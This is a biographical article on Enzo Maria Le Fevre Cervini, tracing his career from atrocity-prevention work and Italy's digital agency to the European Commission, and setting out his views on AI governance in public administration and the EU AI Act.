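# Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini: his career and his views on AI in public administration

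## Education and work on preventing mass atrocities, 2001 to 2017

Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini, who usually signs as Enzo Maria Le Fevre, is an Italian official at the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. He is a head of sector, leading a team within a unit, at the Directorate-General for Digital Services (DIGIT), which provides digital services to other Commission departments, according to the Commission's *Digital Services* page. His team works on information management and AI, according to RegHorizon's 2026 speaker page, *Enzo Maria Le Fevre Cervini*, which also lists him as a senior researcher at the University of Buenos Aires.

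Most of the record of his career comes from documents that he wrote or probably supplied. Three are on the website of Italy's defence ministry, the Ministero della Difesa: a CV that he signed in January 2024, which is the fullest; a shorter one that he signed a year later (Le Fevre, 2025); and an undated biography in Italian. They agree on the outline of his career but differ on a fair number of titles and dates. Outside organisations confirm some of the posts. His own word is the only source for several of the early ones, though that is no reason to doubt them.

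### Degrees at Roma Tre

Le Fevre earned all his degrees up to 2017 at Roma Tre, a public university in Rome. For his first degree, he studied peace, cooperation and development from October 2001 to March 2007 and wrote a thesis on new ways of intervening in cities after urban conflict. He then studied for a master's in international relations from October 2007 to June 2012, graduating with full marks and honours. His master's thesis was on "the global architecture for the prevention of genocide and mass atrocities". By the time he finished it, he had spent most of five years helping to build part of that architecture, first in Brussels and then in Budapest.

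He began a doctorate in January 2013 on a full scholarship and completed it in June 2016. He then spent a postdoctoral year, from October 2016 to September 2017, working on the public law of agriculture and fisheries. The doctorate was in international law according to both CVs, but in political science according to RegHorizon. Roma Tre's catalogue lists the thesis, Le Fevre (2016), under international law but in the collection of the political science department, which explains the discrepancy.

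The thesis is about what sovereignty means. In the classical sense, which Le Fevre traces from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, a sovereign state holds supreme authority over its subjects, and how it treats them is largely its own affair. In the newer sense, a state must protect the people who live under it, because that protection justifies its authority. A government that massacres them, or stands by while others do, has failed in this duty.

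In 2005 United Nations member states adopted a version of this idea called the responsibility to protect. It covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The UN later sorted the duties into three "pillars". Each state must protect its own population; other states should help it to do so; and if it plainly fails, they should act together through the UN. The Security Council had not been enthusiastic, but it reaffirmed the 2005 text a year later in resolution 1674. *The responsibility to protect*, an account by Sermig, an Italian Catholic peace organisation, notes that the Council and other bodies have invoked the doctrine in only a few cases.

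Le Fevre tied this doctrine to a second one, human security. The UN Development Programme introduced that term in its 1994 *Human Development Report* (Arienzo, 2024). The programme divided human security into seven dimensions: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. Under this doctrine, security depends on whether people can eat, earn a living and go about unharmed, not only on whether the country's borders are safe.

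Le Fevre argues that no country is immune to mass atrocities, but that unstable developing countries are most often unable to protect their populations. These countries are fragile partly because their people lack security in the broad, seven-part sense. In his view, a state that provides human security therefore also removes the causes of atrocities, long before anyone has to discuss sending troops, and other states owe help to a government that cannot manage alone. He ends with ten elements that states should guarantee, including education, inclusion, disarmament, accountability and intervention. If a state fails or refuses to guarantee them, the task passes to the international community.

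Le Fevre's case for a duty to provide human security is weaker than the case for a duty to protect people from four named crimes. The narrower duty rests on a text that governments agreed to. He grounds the far wider one in a moral responsibility and in a right that he finds "indirectly incorporated" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A lawyer could accept the narrow duty and still reject the wide one. Arienzo objects on different grounds, reading human security as part of a neoliberal way of governing that puts individuals and communities "at work" on their own economic self-management. If this reading is right, the concept shifts the burden from the state onto the people it was supposed to protect, which is close to the opposite of the thesis's aim.

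The emphasis on prevention has held up better. Panellists marking the doctrine's twentieth anniversary said it had helped shift the debate from reacting to atrocities towards preventing them, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *11th Meeting of the Global Network of R2P Focal Points Outcome Document*. They also acknowledged political resistance and gaps in practice.

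### From Khartoum to Budapest

Le Fevre worked throughout his studies. The first job on his 2024 CV is a year as an officer at the Glocal Forum in Rome, an organisation that promoted cooperation between cities, starting in September 2002. From February to June 2004, as the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, became an international concern, he was an "expert" at the Italian embassy in Khartoum. He does not describe his duties there. From September 2004 to July 2017 he was an expert in conflict transformation with an organisation called Peacedevelopment.

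He says he was an associate researcher at Columbia University's Center for International Conflict Resolution, in New York, from March 2006 to September 2010. The post began a year before he had his first degree and overlapped with jobs in Brussels and Budapest, so it was presumably not full-time. The defence ministry's biography also includes Columbia, but he left both Columbia and Sudan out of the 2025 CV.

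In September 2007 Le Fevre became a programme coordinator at the Madariaga – College of Europe Foundation, a Brussels think tank linked to the College of Europe, a postgraduate school of European studies. According to the biography, Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief, appointed him to coordinate a European programme for preventing genocide and mass atrocities. The College of Europe (2007) reported the launch of such a programme in its newsletter. The foundation and the Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency for peace work, began the preparatory phase on 1 September 2007, the same day Le Fevre started his post according to his 2024 CV. They planned six months of contacts with EU governments and institutions to find out what Europe would need to act on early signs of mass violence. The newsletter item does not name Le Fevre, but Solana had asked for the programme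 and chaired the foundation's board, so the appointment is plausible.

Behind the programme lay a study from 2006. A steering group under David Hamburg, a former president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, had looked into what Europe could do about genocide. According to the Budapest Centre's *Foundation for the International Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities*, a page on the centre's origins, the group recommended a European centre for preventing such crimes, and Hungary's government took up the proposal with a feasibility study in 2008 and 2009. (On that page Solana appears as co-chair of the group; the College of Europe mentions only a personal representative of his.)

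From October 2008 to July 2011, Le Fevre was a special adviser to Hungary's foreign ministry, and the biography describes his task as coordinating the creation and development of the new foundation. Those dates are consistent with other accounts. Diplomacy & Trade's *Budapest center against the violation of human rights* (2010) reported that the foreign minister, János Martonyi, and the heads of two Budapest universities signed the founding deed in October 2010. The foundation was registered on 14 January 2011. These other accounts do not mention Le Fevre, so the evidence for the size of his role in the founding comes from the biography alone.

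The *Consolidated Text of the Deed of Foundation* (2017) of the Foundation for the International Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities makes early warning the foundation's main task. The foundation is to prepare indicators that genocide or similar crimes may be coming, do the research behind them, and turn the results into recommendations specific enough for governments to act on in time. It may also talk confidentially with the parties to a conflict and offer to mediate. The founders, Central European University and the Károli Gáspár University of the Reformed Church, wanted it to have close ties with the UN's special adviser on genocide and the EU's foreign policy chief. They contributed 1.1 million forints, about 4,000 euros at the time, and counted on donations and public grants for the rest of the funding.

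A body now called the Budapest Centre for Dialogue and Mass Atrocities Prevention does the foundation's practical work. The Centre divides its activities into planning prevention policy, research and cooperation, and dialogue. Le Fevre ran research and cooperation. The Centre reported that in November 2014 he lectured on the responsibility to protect to senior staff of international police units in Vicenza. In September 2015 the Centre held talks with the West African regional body ECOWAS about an African task force on mass atrocities. He later listed among his publications a 2018 study of the African Union's capacity to prevent such crimes. These activities don't show whether a warning from the Centre ever changed what a government did, which is always hard to establish in prevention work.

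Sources give different titles for him at the centre. The centre's news items and the biography list him as director for research and cooperation. The 2024 CV lists him as vice president from 30 September 2010, and the 2025 CV as a member of the board from 1 October 2010. Both dates are a little over two weeks before the deed was signed. In 2024 the two universities transferred their founders' rights and obligations to him and László Molnár. Under the 2017 deed, those rights include choosing and dismissing the trustees.

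### Development aid, asylum and fisheries

Through the centre, Le Fevre became co-chair of a "community of practice", a network of outside organisations under a World Bank forum on law and development. His 2025 CV lists the World Bank as his employer and dates the role from 2008 to 2011, but it was not a staff job, and the dates are almost certainly a slip. The Auschwitz Institute (2013), a New York organisation that promotes genocide prevention among policymakers, announced in April 2013 that it had just created the group, after a round table in Washington at which Le Fevre spoke for the Budapest centre. The biography says he was co-chair from 2013. *The BCMAP joins the GFLJD's CoP Legal Aspects of Forced Displacement*, a centre news item by D'Alessandro, supports this by placing the group's founding in early 2013.

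The network wanted aid agencies to view their projects through what it called a mass atrocity lens. Before funding a programme in a fragile country, an agency would ask whether the money reduced or worsened the poverty and exclusion that can lead to mass violence. The Budapest Centre's *Mass atrocities prevention and development* describes sessions on fragile states in October 2013 and on national aid agencies in April 2014, and a session on private companies planned for October 2014. Le Fevre used the same reasoning in his doctoral thesis, which he was writing in those years. When the centre joined a sister network on displaced people, D'Alessandro quoted him on "state responsibility to guarantee human security to all individuals", whatever their nationality.

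By then, migration had become a second field for him. According to the biography, he advised Italy's foreign ministry on immigration from 2014 to 2017, though neither CV lists this post. His 2025 CV adds a 2014 job as research coordinator at UNIMED, a network of Mediterranean universities.

His work for the interior ministry is better documented, because his name appears in the ministry's report. In January 2015, after a record year for arrivals by sea, the ministry set up a study group to assess the costs and benefits of Italy's spending on receiving asylum seekers. *Rapporto sull'accoglienza di migranti e rifugiati in Italia* (Golini, Costa and colleagues, 2015) lists ten members, including Le Fevre as a lecturer in international law at LUISS, a private university in Rome. He had taught there since 2009 according to one CV and 2010 according to the other. The other members included a statistician,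 an economist and officials from the ministry and local government. The members received no fee. The ministry gave them six months, then extended the work to the end of October.

The report described a reception system that had grown quickly. Some 170,100 people landed in Italy in 2014, up from 42,925 the year before. According to the Ministero dell'Interno's (2015) abstract of the report, about 99,000 people were living in reception centres by October 2015, 72% of them in temporary ones. The group put the cost for 2015 at roughly 1.16 billion euros, or 0.14% of public spending, and said that much of it stayed in the local economy as wages and rent. It also collected examples of good local practice and proposed changes to how the state organised reception and explained it to the public. One chapter covers the legal duties of reception in international, European and Italian law, the subject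 closest to Le Fevre Cervini's own. In January 2016 the Budapest Centre reported that he had helped to present the English edition in Rome, alongside the junior minister who had promoted the study.

According to the biography, from 2015 to 2017 Le Fevre followed fisheries and aquaculture talks for Italy's agriculture ministry at the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that studies and compares its members' public policies. He also worked on revising Italy's three-year plan for the sector. Neither CV lists this as a post, but his postdoctoral year was on the same subject, and he lists himself as co-author of a 2016 book on fisheries law. The book's table of contents, under the name of his doctoral supervisor, Carletti (2024), has one part on the OECD and the economics of fishing and another that treats the conservation of fish stocks as a question of security, so the subject may be closer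 to his earlier work than it seems. He was still in his postdoctoral year in March 2017, when he joined Italy's digital agency, AgID, where he would deal with the OECD again.

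## Italy's digital agency and the OECD study of emerging technologies, 2017 to 2020

The Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale (AgID) is the agency in the Italian prime minister's office responsible for digitalising public administration. One of its main instruments is a Three-Year Plan that sets out how public bodies should build digital services, including the minimum security measures they must adopt and the channels through which they can buy software. According to AgID's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law of September 2025 made it one of Italy's two national AI authorities, alongside the cybersecurity agency. It now accredits and monitors the organisations that check whether AI systems comply with the rules.

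In his 2025 CV, Le Fevre gives his full title at the agency as senior expert in international and European affairs, in the office that coordinated its international activities. He stayed for exactly three years, from 13 or 14 March 2017 depending on the CV, which suggests a fixed-term contract. He was an international lawyer when he joined, and neither CV shows any training in computing or AI before 2021. His known work at AgID fits that background. He took part in a national white paper on AI and coordinated a study in which some twenty governments shared their experiences.

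### The 2018 white paper

In March 2018 a task force assembled by the agency published AgID's white paper, *Libro Bianco sull’Intelligenza Artificiale al servizio del cittadino* (2018), on AI in the service of citizens. The task force had put a draft online on 13 February and let anyone comment on it, paragraph by paragraph, until 12 March. It received more than 100 comments and suggestions and reported adopting a great many of them. The final version is dated the same month, so the task force must have revised the draft quickly.

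The white paper lists Le Fevre among about thirty contributors from AgID and the government's public administration department. He was not in the separate coordination group, which had another thirty members. There is no way to tell which passages he wrote, so the paper is better evidence of what he was working on in 2018 than of his opinions.

The task force organised the document around nine challenges. It put ethics first because it thought every other question depended on it, and laid down the principle that AI must serve people and never the reverse. On the second challenge, technology, it mainly acknowledged that AI could reproduce only a few narrow abilities of the human mind. The third was skills, both for citizens and for the officials who would have to choose the systems and work with them. The fourth was data. Many AI systems learn from examples labelled by people, so they pick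 up those people's errors and prejudices. A further problem was that public offices collected data separately, often in incompatible formats.

The task force came closest to describing actual disputes in its fifth challenge, the legal context. A public body has to be open about how it reaches its decisions. If software helps to make one, the citizen's interest in knowing how the software works conflicts with the copyright of whoever wrote it. Someone must also be legally responsible for the result, even when the program decided alone. The task force wanted transparent algorithms and databases, clear responsibility for those who use them, and safeguards against pervasive social control through public data. Le Fevre later encountered the same problems when he wrote about AI in courts.

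The sixth challenge was managing change inside public offices, where the task force wanted AI to assist staff, not replace them. The seventh was inequality, which AI could reduce by making services easier to use or increase if it learned from discriminatory data. The eighth was measuring AI's impact on people's lives as well as on the efficiency of offices. The task force admitted that public bodies usually did this too rarely. The ninth, "the human being", concerned how the public imagines AI. The task force proposed that artists and designers work alongside engineers to give people a better picture of AI than science fiction had.

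The task force then made ten recommendations. It asked for a national platform to collect labelled data and run open tests on AI systems before public bodies released them. It also wanted the state to publish the results of algorithms that had processed public data, including the parameters of neural networks (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), unless this endangered privacy or security. Outsiders could then reproduce and check the work. Other recommendations covered language resources for Italian, training for officials and a national competence centre to forecast and measure the effects of AI. The recommendations were not binding, and the task force said the list would change as the debate went on.

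AgID's advice to individual offices was more cautious than its recommendations to the state. It said that AI is not always a panacea, and that offices should first work out which process it could really help, then budget for it, try it on a small scale and get the data in order. One example was the city council of Trento, in northern Italy, which had tested software that simplified the wording of its online services. A first evaluation found that the time needed to complete an application and the number of requests for further information both fell by half, and that the council accepted applications 40% faster. Those are large effects for such a modest tool, but AgID did not say how many people took part.

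### Twenty countries and a working paper

Meanwhile, AgID was also leading a group under the E-Leaders, the OECD's working party of senior digital-government officials. The group's subject was "emerging technologies", which in practice meant mainly AI and blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold in identical copies. Each new batch of entries includes a short code calculated from the batch before it, so altering an old entry breaks the sequence of codes, and the other copies show what was changed. In 2018 many people expected blockchain to change how governments keep land registers, identity records and accounts.

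The group presented its first report at the E-Leaders meeting in Seoul in October 2018. According to AgID's *Emerging Technologies in the PA* (2018), the report mapped the first strategies, investments and best practices of 19 countries and the European Commission. Besides Italy, the countries were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Estonia, Finland, Korea, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Panama, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. Six of the 19 were Latin American. The United States, Germany, France and Japan were missing, so the report was not a full survey of rich countries' governments.

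On 20 September 2019 the OECD published a longer version as a working paper, *State of the art in the use of emerging technologies* (Ubaldi, Le Fevre and colleagues, 2019). It sets out the main opportunities and challenges for the public sector, based on first results from 20 countries. Four of its eight authors had already worked together on the Italian white paper. Le Fevre, Elisa Petrucci and Claudio Biancalana were on the same staff list, and Barbara Ubaldi, who led the OECD's digital-government work, had sat in the coordination group. The other four were Chan Yang, Nanni Hiltunen, Pietro Marchionni and Daniela Maria Intravaia.

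Le Fevre wrote in a post about the paper, *The state of the art in the use of emerging technologies*, that he had coordinated it over two years and that colleagues at AgID and officials from the other governments had helped to draft it. He said the OECD then turned the first draft into "a mature document". By that time Greece and Latvia had joined the list of countries and Mexico had dropped off it. AgID's account of the Seoul meeting confirms that Italy led the group but does not name him. His place as second author, directly after the OECD's official, is good evidence that he coordinated the work.

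One weakness of the method was that the governments that supplied the evidence also helped to write it up, and officials tend to be proud of their pilot projects. A collection of best practices can show what a government has tried, but it is a poor guide to what failed or how much difference the successes made.

In his post, Le Fevre wrote that AI and blockchain could make the public sector more agile, efficient and user-friendly and, "as a result, more trustworthy". He said governments could help by strengthening national research and turning its results into public services. But he considered the role of these technologies in the public sector "not really mature yet". Governments had published AI strategies or were about to, and he counted more than 100 documents on ethical AI around the world, but the group found mostly experiments and pilots in government offices. The group added recommendations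 to help governments cope with what he called a coming technological tsunami.

The step from efficiency to trust is the weakest part of this argument. A benefits office that uses AI to reject claims in seconds is more efficient, but people whose claims it wrongly rejects will not trust it more, especially if nobody can explain the decision. The Italian task force had seen this when it wrote about transparency and legal responsibility. Delegates in Seoul also looked beyond efficiency and discussed the legal context and managing data properly, which AgID called the real engine of AI. When a Commission portal announced the paper in October 2019 (Interoperable Europe, *State of the art in the use of emerging technologies*, 2019), one reader, Victoria Kalogirou, singled out its overviews of what hinders adoption and what makes it possible.

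Argentina was in the group in Seoul and still in it when the paper came out, so its officials were Le Fevre's counterparts. He dealt with them on Italy's behalf, and neither CV lists a post in Argentina's government. But the contact may well have helped his academic career. Le Fevre dates his first post at an Argentine university to August 2019, a month before the OECD published the paper.

Accounts of his career also mention two roles from this period that neither CV lists: reviewing digital-government plans for Colombia and Brazil, and serving as a United Nations expert in 2018. The first probably refers to the OECD's reviews of the two countries, both from 2018. The *Digital Government Review of Colombia* covers who governs digital policy, how the state uses open data and online platforms to involve citizens, and how it can keep its policies coherent when its regions differ so much. Le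 Fevre's involvement is plausible because the OECD often asks officials from other governments to act as peer reviewers, and he already worked with Colombians in the thematic group (Brazil was not a member). Confirming it would require an OECD document that names him. The UN role is harder to assess because it is unclear which group he advised or on what.

### What became of blockchain and AI in government

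The OECD returned to blockchain a little over a year later in *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government* (Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues, 2020). The 2019 paper and an earlier OECD one had together identified hundreds of blockchain initiatives in dozens of countries. Lindman and colleagues found that few of these had since got beyond a small pilot or a proof of concept, and that the effect on the public sector had been minimal.

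Some projects did work, and they show that a blockchain can be useful even in a limited role. Estonia's information systems authority uses one to protect registers such as those for health and inheritance. It stores a checksum, a short code calculated from a record. If someone changes the record, its new code no longer matches the stored one, which reveals the tampering. Citizens don't need to know about this process. Lindman and colleagues found that projects tended to succeed when they had a clear purpose and a focus on users, and to fall short when they aimed to overturn an existing service or when the law was uncertain. They acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal.

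They also listed ten myths about blockchain in the public sector, including the idea that it is a general-purpose technology like AI. If they were right, "emerging technologies" was never a very good category for the 2019 study. It grouped a tool for certain kinds of record-keeping with a family of methods that has uses in nearly every office, mainly because governments were excited about both at the same time. Le Fevre's later publications are mostly about AI, so he seems to have ended up giving it priority over blockchain.

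Government use of AI has grown a great deal since then, so the 2018 and 2019 findings are dated. The OECD (2025) examined 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government in its report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which Ubaldi helped to manage. It found AI most often in public services, civic engagement and justice, and much less often in policy evaluation and civil service management. Many projects were still stuck at the pilot stage, as they had been in 2019. The report's chapter *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission database of nearly 1,500 projects, of which 58% were still in planning, development or testing. The OECD had followed the subject since 2019 and had expected governments to be further along. Most of its own 200 cases had passed the pilot stage, but it attributes this partly to selection, since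 finished projects leave more public information behind.

The reasons were a shortage of skilled people and trouble getting good data or sharing it, both found in nearly every part of government. Both would have been familiar to the Italian task force. The OECD traced most of the trouble with sharing to weak data governance (the rules and checks on how an organisation collects, cleans, protects and uses data). Only 59% of its member countries had a data strategy for the public sector.

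According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of the 36 member countries with data use AI in at least one area of government. (The United States and Germany did not take part in the survey.) Only 14 of them require a risk assessment before a system goes into use, although AgID's task force had asked in 2018 for open testing before release. Only ten report measuring the impact of any of their AI projects, even though half say they consider evidence of likely savings or efficiency when deciding whether to adopt one.

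## The European Commission and university posts, 2019 to the present

Le Fevre left AgID in mid-March 2020 and less than three weeks later started at the European Commission, where he still works. When he joined the Commission, he had already taken up two academic posts in Buenos Aires and joined the board of a foundation in Rome. In 2023 he also began teaching at a university in Spain. Most of what he has published on AI since 2020 comes from his work outside the Commission.

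### What DIGIT does

DIGIT mainly serves people inside the EU institutions. It buys and runs much of the technology that Commission staff work with, including their tools for collaborating and sharing information, and it also supports the other institutions. Its work includes both new technology and routine office services. In the last months of 2024, the European Commission announced a DIGIT pilot of GPT@EC, a secure generative AI tool for its staff, and a DIGIT call for tenders for printing, copying and scanning.

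The department also helps national administrations. In an interview, Leontina Sandu, one of Interoperable Europe's directors, lists data and AI platforms, electronic signatures, cloud services and interoperability (the exchange of information between separate systems). She says all of it is meant to improve public administration.

The Commission department DG Connect enforces the EU's rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI, according to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page. DIGIT is a separate department and does not draft or enforce the EU's AI law. The two are easy to confuse, partly because they share a commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, whom the Commission lists at the head of DIGIT's leadership.

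DIGIT's AI policy work covers only the Commission's own offices. According to a vacancy notice (European Commission, 2026), its unit B.1, which covers data, AI and the web, leads on AI@EC, the Commission's plan for developing and adopting "lawful, safe and trustworthy" AI internally. The unit also advises colleagues on governance, compliance and risk.

Le Fevre's role at the European Commission is closer to that of an AI user than a regulator, though seeing the Commission's name beside his on an article about AI might suggest otherwise. His department has to follow the rules when it uses AI, as a ministry or a company would.

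### From team leader to head of sector

Le Fevre's 2024 CV has three entries for the Commission. He was a team leader from 31 March 2020 to 15 July 2022, in a department he does not name. On 16 July 2022 he became a head of sector at the Directorate-General for Informatics. The third entry, from 1 November 2023, lists the same rank and is separate only because the department had become the Directorate-General for Digital Services.

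In his 2025 CV, he reduces all this to one line, head of sector at the Commission since 1 April 2020. That date is more than two years too early for the higher post. He shortened nearly everything in that CV, so the error seems to come from condensing the entry, and the 2024 dates are the ones to use.

Neither post is especially senior. The European Commission's *Team Leader* (2025) notice advertised a post in DIGIT's unit B.1 at grades AD5 to AD8, on a scale for administrators that runs from AD5 to AD16. A head of sector has more responsibility but still reports to a head of unit. Sandu held both of those posts before becoming a director, and she counts head of sector as her first management job.

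The European Commission (2023) described such a manager's duties when it advertised for a head of DIGIT's "Data and AI Operations" sector. The head would lead a team of specialists, decide the technical direction, make the business case for the sector's services and plan their delivery, with outside contractors where necessary. Le Fevre's job is probably similar, but he runs a different sector, and neither CV describes his duties or gives his grade.

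### His present remit

The most recent description of his job lists him as head of the Information Management Sector. It appears in *La quíntupla hélice de la inteligencia artificial*, a 2026–27 course guide from the Universidad Pontificia de Salamanca (UPSA), where he teaches. RegHorizon's description also mentions AI and information architecture, and places the work in the Commission's "collaborative environment", presumably the online workspace that staff share.

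Information management covers how an organisation names, files, keeps and eventually deletes its documents, and who may open them. Information architecture is the underlying set of categories, labels and links that let people and software find things. Generative AI has made both more important. A tool that answers staff questions from the organisation's own files may present an old draft as current policy if nobody has marked it as out of date. It may also show a confidential note to someone who should not see it if the permissions are wrong. A better model will not fix either problem. The OECD found similar trouble with data in nearly every part of government, so his sector works on one of the main obstacles to using AI in public administration.

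His achievements there are harder to establish because his CVs and biographies do not connect him with any particular DIGIT project. The 2023 vacancy notice assigned GPT@EC to Data and AI Operations, although a head of sector who works on AI would be an obvious person to link with it. AI@EC belongs to unit B.1, and no evidence places him in that unit.

### A master's degree in Madrid

Le Fevre had worked on AI policy for more than three years before he formally studied the subject. From October 2021 to October 2022, while employed at the Commission, he took a master's in AI for public services (AI4GOV) at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, graduating with honours. The degree is the only technical qualification on either CV. The Commission made him a head of sector three months before he finished it, so completing it can't have been a condition of the promotion.

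The degree fills a gap in his technical knowledge. An international lawyer can coordinate a study of what governments are doing with AI, as he did for the OECD, without knowing much about how the systems work, but running a team that puts them into use requires more of that knowledge. Still, one year of study aimed at public services doesn't make him a computer scientist, and his publications are about law, institutions and policy.

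### Teaching AI governance in Salamanca

According to his CV, Le Fevre became an adjunct professor at UPSA, which belongs to the Spanish bishops' conference, on 26 September 2023. He teaches on its master's in the ethical governance of AI. The programme began the same day, according to its first-year brochure, *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial*, so he has probably been on the staff from the start. The philosophy faculty and an institute for European studies and human rights set up the programme together so that students from any profession could learn to design and use AI with respect for human rights. They promised practical skills such as auditing algorithms.

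The programme is online and in Spanish. It now has 25 places at 4,140 euros each, according to the June 2026 edition of UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial*. Le Fevre is responsible for one compulsory course, "the quintuple helix of AI", which has grown from two credits to three out of the programme's 60. This year it runs from 15 September 2026 to 31 January 2027, on Tuesdays and Wednesdays from 7 to 9 p.m. UPSA's *Trabajo de Fin de Máster* also lists him as one of the teachers for the final thesis.

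The helix in the title is a metaphor from the study of innovation. In 2000 Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff described universities, industry and government as three intertwined strands that produce new technology. Elias Carayannis and David Campbell later added the public. In 2012, with Thorsten Barth, they added the natural environment and presented global warming as both a challenge to innovation and a driver of it. All three papers are on Le Fevre's reading list, along with the OECD's AI principles and the 2019 working paper he co-wrote.

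His own five strands are instead government, academia, industry, non-profit organisations and society. Government makes the rules on privacy, security and biased algorithms. Academia does research and trains experts, and industry turns the results into products. Non-profits press for transparency, fairness and equal access, while society takes part in using AI responsibly. He has in effect split the public into non-profits and society, and dropped the environment. The course does look at how AI could serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, some of which are environmental, but none of its five parts is about the energy or materials AI uses.

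The scheme helps show students that a ministry cannot govern AI alone, but it presents each group mostly in its best role, and in practice the roles conflict. Governments regulate AI companies and also buy from them. Universities that are supposed to supply independent experts may depend on industry for money and computing power. Another course on the programme, on big technology companies and human rights, may well cover some of this. Le Fevre's assignment is a good corrective because students who do it properly will soon find guidelines that changed very little. They write one paper, which determines their whole grade, using real cases they collect to analyse how the five groups actually use ethical guidelines.

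The staff list also includes Gianluca Misuraca, the executive director of the Madrid master's that Le Fevre took. The Salamanca programme's co-director, Cecilia Celeste Danesi, is a lawyer who trained at the University of Buenos Aires and now teaches and does research there. Two others on the list, the computer scientist Diego Fernández Slezak and the philosopher Tomás Balmaceda, also teach at Buenos Aires. Le Fevre had been a researcher there for almost four years when the programme opened, so his invitation may have come through that university.

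### Rome and Viterbo

His longest teaching post is at LUISS, which he still listed as current in January 2025. His title on the 2024 CV is "contracted professor", which in Italy means someone who teaches a course under contract without holding a permanent chair. According to the Italian Ministry of Defence's biography of him, he teaches international law and diplomacy there, which are closer to his earlier career than to AI.

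According to the same biography, he teaches digital governance in the engineering department of the University of Tuscia in Viterbo, north of Rome. Neither CV lists this post. The biography mentions his seat on the Olivetti board, which he took in November 2019, but not his job at the Commission. It was therefore probably written in the winter of 2019–20, and he must have been teaching at Tuscia around then. It is unknown how long he stayed.

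Le Fevre joined the board of the Fondazione Adriano Olivetti in Rome on 1 November 2019 and has represented the foundation at public events. He was still a board member in January 2024. Adriano Olivetti ran his family's typewriter company and thought that it owed something to the social and cultural life of the people around it. The foundation dates from 1962, soon after his death, and works on institutions, the economy, community, and art and architecture, according to *Fondazione Adriano Olivetti* by Philea, an association of European foundations. Le Fevre's 2025 CV omits the board seat, but it also omits Salamanca and both of his Argentine posts, so the omission does not show that he had stepped down.

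### The link with Argentina

Le Fevre took up two university posts in Argentina in 2019. On 1 August he became a visiting professor at Universidad Austral, a private university, where his subject is global policies on AI. On 9 November he became a senior researcher at UBA IALAB, the Innovation and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires law faculty.

The 2024 CV is the only source for the Austral post, and it is unclear whether he still holds it. The research post is better documented. UPSA's guides for 2026–27 list his subject at the laboratory as international practices in digital governance, while RegHorizon lists it as the governance of emerging technologies, the digital transformation of the public sector and AI ethics. The laboratory has also published some of his work on AI. He was working at AgID in Rome when he took up both posts and moved to the Commission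 a few months later, so he has presumably done the Argentine work remotely or on short visits.

Neither CV lists a post in the Argentine government, although some people take him for a former Argentine official. The defence ministry's biography, RegHorizon and the UPSA guides don't list one either. Both CVs list only Italian nationality.

His CVs are incomplete. They leave out his advisory work for Italy's foreign ministry, and they may also have omitted a brief consultancy for an Argentine ministry. A regular government job in Buenos Aires is much less likely, because he went almost straight from AgID to the Commission, which has left no time for one since March 2017.

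The mistake is understandable, though, because he lists both Italian and Spanish as mother tongues, belongs to an Argentine laboratory that studies AI in public institutions, and worked with Argentine officials in the OECD group.

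## His writing on AI in courts and public services

Le Fevre has written about AI mainly for Latin American readers. In 2020 he gave an online talk on AI ethics to an Argentine academy. He then wrote an article and a study on AI in the courts for CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. He also worked on a study of ChatGPT that UBA IALAB, his laboratory in Buenos Aires, published in 2023. He supports the use of AI in public offices under certain conditions, which are the more useful part of what he wrote.

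### The 2020 talk on AI ethics

In August 2020, four months after joining the Commission, Le Fevre spoke from Brussels in a series of online talks on ethics and intelligent systems, which the National Academy of Sciences of Buenos Aires held every Wednesday until the end of the year. The legal philosopher Martino organised the series and collected the written versions in a book (Martino, 2021), which lists Le Fevre in the second session. The first was on 5 August and the third on 19 August, so he must have spoken on 12 August. Martino introduces him as young but among the best informed on the subject, because he worked at the Commission.

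The written version is only about a page long. Le Fevre begins with the many countries that had started to face the challenges of AI since 2018, and with the United Nations' view that states should use data and technology mainly to support social protection and welfare. He then turns to the European guidelines on trustworthy AI, under which a system must comply with the law, respect ethical principles and be robust, both technically and in its social setting. He calls such rules fundamental to a healthy coexistence between people and technology, but raises three doubts about them that he leaves unresolved. He asks whether it makes sense to write ethical rules for a technology that has not reached even 20% of its potential, whether it would not be fairer to write them for its products, and whether the rules are really for the technology or for human beings and their cultural and social biases.

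His phrasing suggests that he leaned towards regulating products. He gives no source for the 20%, and nobody could measure it without knowing what AI will eventually do, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Rules for a whole technology with unknown uses tend to be too vague to guide anyone or too specific to last. A product has a purpose and users, so an auditor can, for example, test a program that sorts benefit claims on real claims.

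Other speakers in Martino's book saw the problem differently. Horacio Granero, who shared the session with Le Fevre, argued that codes of ethics are aspirations that raise more questions than they answer. He said people around the world increasingly agree on a few principles, such as transparency and privacy, but disagree about what they mean. Elisa Palomino Angeles preferred regulation to leaving ethics to the designers, because a few companies dominate the digital market and engineers build what their clients order. Her point is a problem for a product-by-product approach, because if the same few companies supply the technology inside everyone's products, an office that checks only the finished product may do so after the important choices have been made.

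The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI, as he had suggested. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on others it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest unregulated. A system that helps a judge research the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk, but one that only removes names from published rulings is not, even if both use the same language model. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for science, which fits the idea that a technology still in the laboratory does not need such rules yet.

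The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. During the negotiations, which the release of ChatGPT made more urgent, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of others build into their products. These duties apply however the model is used. Developers must document the model and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

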